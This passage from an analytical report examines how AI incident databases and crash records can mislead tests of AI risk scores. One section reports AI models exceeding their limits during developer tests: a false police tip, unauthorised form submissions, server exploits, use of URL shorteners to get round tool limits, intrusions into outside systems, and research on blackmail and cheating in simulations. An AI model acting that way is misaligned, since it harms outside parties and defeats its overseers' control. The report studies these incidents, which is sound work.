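| AIID, May 2024 | 657 | Deployer | Tesla 6%, Facebook 6%, Google 4%, Amazon 3%, OpenAI 3% |
| AIID, March 2025 | 962 | Big Tech developer or deployer | 35% |

The AIID has no field for country, but its most frequent sources in May 2024 were *The Guardian* (143 reports), *The Verge* (95) and *The New York Times* (94). Richards and colleagues describe its reports as almost exclusively English-language. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) processes far more articles, but the OECD says it relies on "reputable international news outlets", so it may miss stories that appear only in local papers.

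These shares alone do not measure reporting bias. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, but it adopted many AI products early and is home to most of the companies in the table, so some of its 46.9% share must come from greater exposure to AI. Similarly, Tesla's 39 incidents may reflect a large number of cars on the road, more crashes per mile or a press that reports every Tesla crash, and readers cannot tell which from the share alone.

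RiskNet provides better evidence that language affects which incidents get recorded. About two thirds of its reports of specific incidents come from Chinese-language collections, whereas China accounts for only 5.9% of AIAAIC's incidents. The comparison is loose because Zhang and colleagues bought a collection of negative Chinese news about AI, counted reports rather than incidents, and covered later years, and because Chinese newspapers also report on foreign events. Still, the purchased collection contributed 177,000 reports, so China's small share in AIAAIC is unlikely to be due to a lack of incidents.

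AI incident databases contain far more records for testing a risk score for American consumer products than for testing one for public services in India. Combining the databases would not remove this skew, because they draw on many of the same newspapers.

### The influence of a few submitters

Few people submit incidents to the AIID regularly. Agarwal and Nene found that by May 2024 the top seven submitters, counting all anonymous submitters as one, had submitted more than 70% of the incidents, and that Daniel Atherton, now the lead editor, had submitted 23%. Atherton's share has since risen to more than half.

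By May 2026 the database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Most contributors submit articles about AI failures that they happen to read rather than searching systematically, although some also use keyword alerts or translation tools to find more.

A cluster of similar incidents can reflect an editor's interests rather than how common the harm is. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They suggested that sampling bias might explain this focus, because a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports. But a single experienced editor probably applies the rules more consistently than a hundred occasional ones would.

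The number of reports attached to an incident is an even worse measure of its importance. In the data that Richards and colleagues used, it ranged from 1 to 58. The AIID's founders had intended it as a rough measure of public interest, but one prolific submitter often adds most of the reports on an incident. One such submitter told the researchers that they stopped when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when they ran out of time. Richards and colleagues therefore decided not to treat report counts as a key factor. Severity weights based on these counts would partly reflect how much time a volunteer had to submit reports.

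AIM has no such volunteers, but publicity inflates its counts in another way. Its software groups articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up story two weeks later can become a new entry. A much-discussed harm can therefore have several records, although most harms have none. In the study of chatbots and self-harm, AIM's matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and stories about general patterns, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

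### What automated searches can recover

Software can read far more news than volunteers can, but that may not solve the problem of missing incidents. Zhang and colleagues start by searching articles for more than 100 AI-related terms. When they tested this search on 9,561 articles already in the AIID or AIAAIC, it found 9,138, a recall of 95.6%.

The 95.6% figure is evidence about only one part of the capture filter, not about the share of AI harms that RiskNet finds. Every article in the test had already passed all six filters to enter another database. A story about unfair loans that never mentions AI would fail the keyword search, but it would probably be missing from the AIID and AIAAIC too, so it would not count as a miss in the test.

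RiskNet loses more articles at a later step, when a language model separates reports of specific incidents from general discussion of AI risk. In a sample of 2,000 AI-related articles, human annotators identified 193 incident reports, and the model found 76% of them. If the two steps miss articles independently, RiskNet keeps about 73% of the relevant reports it has access to.

Only 6,124 of the 9,561 AIID and AIAAIC articles met RiskNet's definition of an incident, which requires, among other things, an identifiable actor, an AI system and a time or place. These requirements make it easier to match reports of the same event, but they exclude stories about gradual harms that have no clear date or location.

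### What developers disclose

Companies seldom add to the public record themselves. AIID editors began tagging official responses to incidents in 2023, and by March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports. Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these did not meet the database's definition of a response. Most of those were reactions from other people or statements that journalists or regulators had requested.

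A developer's disclosure can reveal incidents that no outsider would have found. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The website marked the tip as spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date Anthropic told them as 7 October.

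Even if an officer had read the tip, the police would probably not have attributed it to Claude. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026), the model wrote as a possible witness and left the name and contact fields empty. An officer would naturally have suspected a human hoaxer, and only Anthropic had the logs that connected the text with Claude.

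The authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says the company found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. If that date is right, nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip for the first 72 of the 81 days before the police heard of it. Slow detection, rather than a decision to stay silent, would then explain most of the delay.

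On 9 October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four types of unintended action. Claude had submitted sensitive forms, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits on a web tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

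Such a report omits some details that database editors would normally record. Other sources filled a few of the gaps. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that, according to a State Department official, an Anthropic test model had submitted 19 visa applications in August and one in May. An editor could reasonably count these as one incident, two or twenty.

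The number of recorded incidents also depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026, in transcripts that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity. A developer that had the same four incidents but didn't search for them might have reported none.

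When a company publishes research on its own models' bad behavior, the research can be recorded as an incident even if nobody was harmed. OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), an entry in AIM, covers Anthropic's own research on blackmail and cheating in simulations, and according to its summary, no real-world harm occurred. If a risk score rated Anthropic's models as more dangerous than a secretive competitor's, the incident counts could seem to confirm the rating merely because Anthropic had published more.

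### How reporting can reverse a ranking

Unequal reporting can distort a comparison as well as make it less precise. For example, two hypothetical systems could have the same number of users, so that differences in exposure would not affect the comparison.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harms per year | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reporting probability | 1% | 20% |
| Expected records per year | 10 | 40 |

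A tool for deciding benefit claims might do five times as much harm as a chatbot that journalists use every day, but have only a quarter as many records in the incident database. A test against the database would then favour a risk score that wrongly ranked the chatbot as more harmful.

A causes five times as many harms as B, so the order reverses whenever B's reporting probability is more than five times A's, which in this example means above 5%. A factor of five does not seem extreme, given the roughly 2,000-fold gap between the chatbot answer and the refused loan.

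More data would not help. Over ten years the expected counts would be 100 and 400, and the wrong ranking would look even more certain. Even in a single year, if each harm is recorded or missed independently of the others, the chance that A's count would equal or exceed B's is less than 1 in 20,000. A significance test would therefore strongly support the wrong ranking, because it accounts for chance but not for biased reporting.

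### Which tests each bias spoils

How much a reporting bias matters depends on what it varies with and on what the test is meant to establish.

| Reporting probability | Coverage test | Prediction test of a ranking | Calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low but equal for all systems | Rare harms may be missing | Still fair, with fewer records | Spoiled |
| Higher for systems with high scores | Harms that the scheme neglects are the likeliest to be missing | Spoiled, in the score's favour | Spoiled |
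| Changes over time | Old harms can look new | Fair within one period, spoiled between periods | Spoiled unless the change is known |

If the reporting probability were 1% for both systems above, A would have about 10 records and B about 2. The records would rank A above B about 99 times in 100. A calibration test would fail, because the counts would be far below the true number of harms. A low reporting probability can also hide a whole category from a coverage test. If the probability were 0.024%, a thousand unfairly refused loans would have only about a one-in-five chance of producing any record, again assuming independence.

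Reporting rates differ between systems, and the differences mislead most when they correlate with the risk score. Suppose two systems each cause 500 harms a year, but one has a "high-risk" label that attracts regulators, researchers and journalists. If they find 10% of its harms and 2% of the other's, the recorded counts are 50 and 10. The label then seems to predict a fivefold difference in harm that does not exist. Fixing the score in advance does not prevent this, because the label influences who looks for incidents afterwards.

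The EU AI Act writes a version of this problem into law by requiring providers of high-risk systems, but not minimal-risk ones, to report serious incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* points out that the Act does not require authorities to publish these reports, so the effect on public databases may be modest. But a researcher with access to the authorities' own files would find many incidents from high-risk systems and few from the rest, even if the tiers did not reflect actual risk.

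Selective reporting also affects comparisons between scores and the severity of past incidents. The press may report trivial failures of a famous chatbot but only the worst failures of an obscure medical tool. The medical tool's recorded incidents would then be more severe on average, even if most of its failures were just as trivial. A score that rated the tool's failures as more severe would match the records because of selective reporting.

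The same paper argues that trends are more robust than totals because stable biases cancel out, but this holds only if reporting is stable. If a system's harms fall from 1,000 to 700 in a year while the probability of each being reported rises from 1% to 2%, recorded harms rise from 10 to 14. The records then show a 40% increase even though actual harms fell by 30%.

The mix of recorded harms can shift when editors change what they track. Editors of the AI Incident Database wrote in their roundup for August to October 2025 that they had begun to track harms to "epistemic integrity" more actively. These harms include convincing fake images that change how people judge what they see, and the editors listed 38 related incidents. A risk-scoring scheme that had forecast growth in this category would have gained support from that editorial decision.

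The total number of additions is equally hard to interpret. Editors of the AI Incident Database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, 109 in the next three months, and 148 from May to July 2026. AI may have caused more harm, or the editors may have had more time. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention even though their share of all AI news has fallen, so the volume of AI news also affects the count.

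Government policy can abruptly change how likely a harm is to be reported. In October 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the US government would require AI companies to disclose security incidents. According to Aydogan, the statement behind the mandate did not specify any penalties, so some companies may comply less than others. If they do comply, recorded incidents could rise because companies are disclosing incidents that would previously have gone unreported, and a score published before October could appear to have predicted the rise.

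Incidents that are discovered late cause a similar distortion at the end of any series of incident counts. A researcher who counted July's incidents in September 2026 would have missed the false police tip, and one who counted January's incidents in July would have missed Anthropic's fourth break-in. The most recent months therefore tend to look safer than they were, and a prediction test that stops counting incidents too soon favours low risk scores.

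## Turning incident counts into rates

To turn an incident count into a rate, an analyst divides it by a measure of exposure that matches what was counted. An analyst can divide harmful conversations by all conversations, or crashes by miles driven, but dividing newspaper stories by users gives a figure with no clear meaning. It therefore helps to establish what the count measures before looking for usage data.

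### One failure or thousands

Suppose a faulty update makes a chatbot give 5,000 people the same dangerous advice. This is one defect and 5,000 conversations, and the number of injuries depends on how many people followed the advice. Defects are the right count if a risk score is meant to estimate how often updates go wrong, but conversations or injuries are better if it is meant to estimate how much harm users suffer.

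*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines two categories in the AI Incident Database (AIID), besides incidents, that bear on this choice. An issue is an alleged harm that has not yet occurred or that nobody has detected, such as the finding that small changes to a stop sign can fool image-recognition software. A variant is a further incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already in the database. McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced variants because they expected generative AI to sharply increase the number of incidents, and they wanted to collect inputs that had produced harm and use them in safety tests.

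If someone submitted all 5,000 conversations, they could therefore become one incident with 4,999 variants. Excluding variants gives a count closer to the number of distinct failures, while including them gives one closer to the number of harms. Neither count should include issues, because nobody has yet shown that they have hurt anyone.

Editors also sometimes put many harms into a single entry. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* used a language model to estimate how many wrongful arrests after faulty face matches each AIID entry represented. There were six matching entries for 2022 and six for 2024, but the estimated number of arrests rose from 6 to between 15 and 71. Over the same period, the American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases in each year. If a risk score had forecast a rise in wrongful arrests, the estimated number of arrests would support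 it, but the number of entries and the ACLU's count would not.

### Asking for a rate

The same researchers propose a format called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event, timeframe), which requires an analyst to state the numerator and denominator before searching for data. Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm.

| Part | What it specifies | In the self-harm example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what is at risk | Conversations between US users and chatbots |
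| Opportunity | What exposes them to the harm | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
| Risk event | The harm to count | The chatbot encourages the thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them |
| Timeframe | The period | One calendar year |

Exposure is the number of conversations that fit the subject and the opportunity. Harm is the number of those conversations in which the risk event happens. Other choices of subject and risk event would be equally legitimate. An analyst who chose teenagers as the subject and deaths by suicide as the risk event would get a different rate and find far fewer matching records.

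The researchers rank the evidence for harm and exposure in four tiers, and a rate is only as reliable as the weaker of those two estimates. Tier 1 is a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as a register of crashes. In tier 2, the analyst combines several partial sources, and in tier 3, experts give a plausible range. Tier 4 applies when the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree, and the analyst then gives no estimate.

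The researchers could not answer several of their own questions. They could not classify the trend in wrongful arrests because nobody keeps a full count of face searches by state and local police. They also abandoned their questions about AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms and deepfake investment scams, because attackers do not report their failed attempts.

### Counting chatbot responses to self-harm

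For the chatbot question, the apparent increase from 2024 to 2025 depends heavily on what one counts. The table shows the matches and estimates already mentioned, along with exposure and the number of harms behind the AIID entries.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| AIID entries about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3 |
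| Harms the AIID entries stand for | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | 5,000–55,000 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations at risk (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful conversations per conversation at risk | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Two AIID entries account for nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms. One covers an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide. The other covers a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. But a user who tells ChatGPT about such thoughts is part of the exposure, whether or not the answer is harmful, so the language model seems to have counted as harm some of the exposure that belongs in the denominator.

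The individual cases tripled in both databases, but exposure also tripled, so the observed rate did not change. However, counts of two and six are compatible with anything from a halving to a thirtyfold rise in the underlying number of cases, even if reporting was stable.

The estimates in the last three rows come from user numbers and OpenAI's figures rather than incident records. The researchers began with ChatGPT's published user numbers, counted about 18% of those users as American, and scaled up the result to include other companies' chatbots, using shares of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and multiplied by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests of its models. They simplified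 this share to 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

These steps assume that users of Gemini or Character.AI raise the subject as often as ChatGPT users do, and that those chatbots respond as well as ChatGPT does. OpenAI ran its tests on "challenging" conversations, so the 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. It also published no results for models older than GPT-4o, which came out partway through 2024. The databases provide only a minimum count, and even 10,014 known harms would be far too few to affect an estimate of 4 million.

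The fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from OpenAI's newer test results. If ChatGPT had 60% of users in late 2025 and no other company's chatbot had improved, the 2025 figure would be about 44%, a fall of about a quarter rather than nearly half.

The yearly totals also hide a fall in the second half of 2025, because they show only an increase between the two years. On the researchers' assumptions, harmful conversations peaked at roughly 600,000 a month in July and dropped to about 130,000 in December, close to the level of January 2024.

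### What the 58.6% means

The researchers sort trends into four categories. A harm is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls, "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per exposure rises, and "receding" if both fall. Chatbot responses to self-harm count as mitigating, even though the estimated number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds.

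They judged that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. To allow for this error, they drew random values from these ranges many times and classified each draw. The reported result is 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

Under the researchers' model, the probability that harm per conversation fell is about 82%. Harm per conversation rises in about 14% of draws and hardly changes in the other 4%. To penalize doubt about the direction, the researchers subtract the 14 from the 82, divide the remaining 68 points between mitigating and escalating in the original proportions, and call everything else unclassifiable. The 58.6% for mitigating is therefore not the probability that harm per conversation fell, and most of the 31.6% labeled unclassifiable comes from the penalty.

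The draws also treat harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated one from the other. If the true share of users with such conversations were 0.3% rather than 0.15%, both harm and exposure would double and the rate would stay the same. The rate is uncertain mainly because OpenAI's tests may not reflect actual conversations, and the factors of two and 1.5 are only rough guesses at that uncertainty.

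### Incidents and usage across frontier AI

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted an equivalent of deaths per vehicle mile for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. No such figure exists, so in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, they built an index of incidents and an index of usage, each set to 1 in 2023.

The incident index averages four series: AIID entries on generative or frontier AI, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic about banned accounts, moderated content and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models, which counts double. By 2025 the incident index had grown to 3.77 times its 2023 level and the usage index to 19.26 times, so incidents per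 unit of usage had fallen by about 80%.

Trout and colleagues tested whether any one source drove this result. They recalculated the ratio without each series and then without each pair of series, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left only company disclosures in the incident index, and those have hardly any data for 2023.

This check would not detect an error that most of the series share. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that they have only three annual data points. They consider the incident index a weak measure because it mixes actual harms with allegations in lawsuits and misuse that companies prevented. They also suspect that under-reporting is growing as AI failures become routine. If the probability of reporting had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, that drop could explain the whole decline without any improvement in safety.

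The decline is much smaller in the one comparison where both numbers come from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only 12.5%, while the combined index fell by more than half per year on average. OpenAI's ratio could hide a real improvement, because a company that invests in detection finds more violations. There is good evidence that usage has grown faster than recorded incidents, but much weaker evidence about whether each use has become safer.

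### When biases cancel

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* claims that stable biases cancel out in trends. This holds only if the probability that a harm is reported stays the same from one period to the next. A database that captures only one harm in 10,000 still gives a fair trend if it captured the same share the year before.

Even if the share of each kind of harm that gets reported stays constant, the overall share reported can change when the mix of harms changes. Suppose that in both years, journalists are ten times as likely to report a companion app's failure as a general chatbot's.

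| | Harms in year 1 | Harms in year 2 | Reporting probability, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | 100 | 50 | 10% |
| General chatbot | 100 | 300 | 1% |
| Total harms | 200 | 350 | |
| Expected records | 11 | 8 | |

Harms rise by 75% while records fall by about a quarter. The reporting rate for each product is unchanged, but a larger share of the harm now comes from the one that journalists cover less.

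The condition fails in a real case from the same paper. The researchers compared automated-vehicle crashes in 2024 and 2025 using reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. They counted 537 crashes in about 57 million miles in 2024 and 1,021 in about 187 million miles in 2025, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. They rated the crash data as tier 1, allowed for an error of only about 10%, and put the probability of "mitigating" at 91%.

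Since 16 June 2025, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* has no longer required companies to report some crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of an automated car that another vehicle hits, with minor damage and no other serious consequence. Automated cars are usually the ones that get hit, so this change could remove a lot of reports. The order also lets one company report a crash on behalf of several, which reduces duplicates.

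At the 2024 rate, 187 million miles would have produced about 1,760 crashes, so about 740 missing reports would be enough to explain the entire decline. The new rules probably explain only part of it, but the 91% figure is not adjusted for them.

The mileage is also uncertain. The researchers estimated total mileage by scaling up from Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, using the average of its share of miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). A company's share of crashes is a poor guide to its share of miles unless all companies crash at the same rate per mile, and crash rates are calculated partly to find out whether they do.

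### Crash rates for driverless cars

Automated driving has better data than almost any other use of AI. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, and it can seek fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. Waymo also publishes its mileage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at 170.7 million miles without a human driver through the end of 2025.

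Researchers can also use compulsory reports to check press-based ones. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares the AIID's self-driving incidents with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing automated vehicles. The AIID had at most four incidents a month, while California had up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and allowing for publication delays of up to six months did not raise the correlation much.

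Some disagreement between the AIID and California's reports is expected, because California's include collisions too minor for newspapers to cover. Still, monthly AIID counts were almost useless for identifying the months with more self-driving car collisions. From late 2020 to late 2024, the number of AIID incidents was flat while incidents per mile declined, although the decline could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

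The latest comparison with human drivers in a peer-reviewed journal is a 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues. It uses Waymo's own mileage data and covers 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger have since published a comparison, *Rise of the machines* (2026), for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and submitted it to a journal. Their main difficulty was the numerator, because companies had to report almost any contact, whereas IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that about half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each crash description and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

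| Crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports in NHTSA's files | 1,692 |
| Distinct crashes | 977 |
| Genuine crashes on public roads with the automation on and a usable description | 736 |
| Police report likely or possible | 159 |
| Of these, Waymo cars | 89 |
| Of these, with no human driver | 64 |

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in this period, so the 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Both rates exclude motorways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

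The comparison depends on which crashes are counted. Before Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes, their data included 372 crashes of Waymo cars operating without a driver, or 7.4 per million miles. Compared with the human rate, that would make Waymo's cars look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers. A risk score that rated them as more dangerous would seem correct when checked against the unfiltered reports, but badly wrong when checked against only those comparable to the human data.

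### What still biases the comparison

Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, but only a very large error would reverse the finding that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate. About 203 of the 372 crashes would have to be reportable for the rates to match, more than three times as many as Teoh and colleagues found. The size of the gap is less certain. Counting only the 25 crashes they were sure about makes Waymo's rate 88% lower rather than 68%.

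Their own check gives some reason to doubt their description of the method as conservative. Across all companies, police involvement appears in the files for 16% of the crashes they judged not reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 68% of the reportable ones. That comes to about 180 crashes, somewhat more than the 159 they counted, though police can attend a crash without filing a report.

The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to NHTSA's files, and the model classed 47% of crashes with a named police agency as not reportable. Nearly all of those descriptions didn't mention the police, and omissions like this make automated cars look safer.

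Counting insurance claims avoids relying on what people report to the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. However, liability claims depend partly on who was at fault, so a car that other drivers often hit can still have few liability claims.

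Injury rates are also biased because a driverless car can be empty. Teoh and colleagues found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo, but 31 of its 64 cars had nobody inside. Among the more severe crashes, Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it is not evidence that the software drives better.

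Waymo and the human drivers also used different roads. Waymo's San Francisco service was largely confined to the city, while the human figures include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Lower speeds make severe crashes less likely, but busy streets may produce more minor collisions per mile, so it is hard to say whether the difference favours Waymo or the human drivers. Waymo's advantage also varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin its crash rate was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

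None of this can be extended to other companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes of driverless cars run by Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in 2023, but they couldn't calculate a crash rate without mileage data. They recommend that the government require every company to report its miles by month, location and type of operation.

Jang offers a partial substitute that doesn't require mileage data. Every two-car rear-end crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so human drivers as a group play each role equally often. If a car's risk of being struck depends mainly on how much it drives, the number of times it is struck can stand in for exposure. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another car only 0.12 times for each time they were struck. Without the company that dominates the data, the ratio was 0.14, but the interval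 ran from 0 to 0.45.

This method would make automated cars look safer than they are if they braked abruptly and so got hit more often than their mileage would suggest. Waymo's published mileage allows a check. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers, although the interval around that estimate just includes no difference.

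## How knowing the outcome changes severity ratings

In a crash count, a scratched bumper and a death are one event each. To distinguish them, someone has to rate each event's severity, and that person nearly always knows the outcome. Experiments in psychology and medicine have found that knowing the outcome can change a rating even when the rest of the case is identical. How much this matters for testing a risk score depends on what the rater means by severity.

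### Three meanings of severity

Severity can mean the harm that occurred, the harm that could have occurred, or how bad the conduct or design behind the event was. Two invented cases show how much these can differ. In the first, a hospital's dosing tool confuses milligrams with micrograms and recommends a thousand times the right dose. Its developer never tested for this fault. A nurse visiting from another ward happens to notice the error before anyone gives the drug. In the second, a driverless car is travelling below the speed limit when a man falls from a footbridge right in front of it. The car brakes faster than any human driver could, but the man dies.

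| | Dosing tool | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that occurred | None | One death |
| Harm that could have occurred | Several deaths, if nobody had noticed the fault | One death |
| Conduct or design | Poor | Good |

The car's case is worse if severity means the harm that occurred, and the tool's is worse in the other two senses. A database with a single field called "severity" could rank them either way, depending on how its raters read the word.

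A risk score that forecasts harm should be compared with the total harm that occurred across many incidents, divided by exposure. A single incident is a poor guide because its outcome depends so much on luck. Suppose one fault in a dosing tool kills 1 in 20 of the patients it affects, and another kills 1 in 2,000. A rater who records the worst possible outcome gives both faults the highest severity rating. But among 2,000 affected patients, the first would kill about 100 and the second about one, and a good risk score should reflect that difference.

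Ratings of potential harm are still useful where realised harm is too rare to count, as with catastrophes. But such a rating is itself a forecast, so if a risk score matches it, that shows only that two forecasts agree. Ratings of conduct help to settle who should pay and what to fix, but they are a poor substitute for measuring harm, because how careful a company is doesn't determine how dangerous its product is.

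### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a medical journal's reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic demonstration. Students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one, whether or not it was.

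Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that Britain had won gave it 57%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, students who had read an outcome rated it as more likely than students who had read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the description mentioned that British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who thought Britain had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

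An online register of replications, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful attempt to repeat Fischhoff's work, with 890 participants, and two failed attempts.

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge the same decision or conduct more harshly when it ends badly. It can be hard to separate from hindsight bias, because someone who now thinks a death was likely will also think worse of the decision that led to it. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, addressed this problem by telling raters the probabilities. Twenty undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the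 decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when told that the man died.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Ratings differed clearly even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

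Baron and Hershey point out that a rater who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision. This applies to many AI incidents, because a short record rarely describes the tests a developer ran. A rater may reasonably infer from a death that the testing was careless, but that rating isn't independent evidence about the testing, because it was derived from the death.

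### Experiments with people who review cases

Medicine is the closest parallel to incident rating, because hospitals often ask doctors to review cases that went wrong. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took summaries of 21 cases with anaesthetic complications and wrote a second version of each, changing only the injury. It was mild and reversible in one version and severe and permanent in the other. Experienced anaesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the injury was severe.

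That design compares a bad outcome with a milder one, so it cannot show which of the two judgments was distorted. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) added a version with no outcome. They sent 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, four cases in which the care ranged from excellent to poor, and randomly varied the endings.

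| Case | Quality of care described | Judged adequate after a bad outcome | With no outcome given | After a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | Below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, a patient with a headache who received excellent care, the ending made no significant difference.

A bad outcome roughly halved approval of the care for abdominal pain, while a good outcome hardly changed it. For chest pain, a good outcome tripled approval of poor care, while a bad outcome could hardly lower approval because it was already at 8%. Reviewers who know the outcome can therefore overlook faults as well as exaggerate them, which is a particular worry for near misses. The dosing tool, for example, might get a lenient review because the nurse caught the error.

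Knowing the outcome also changed the doctors' probability estimates. On average, doctors who weren't told how the abdominal case ended put the chance of a bad outcome at 15%, while those who read that the patient had done badly put it at 32%.

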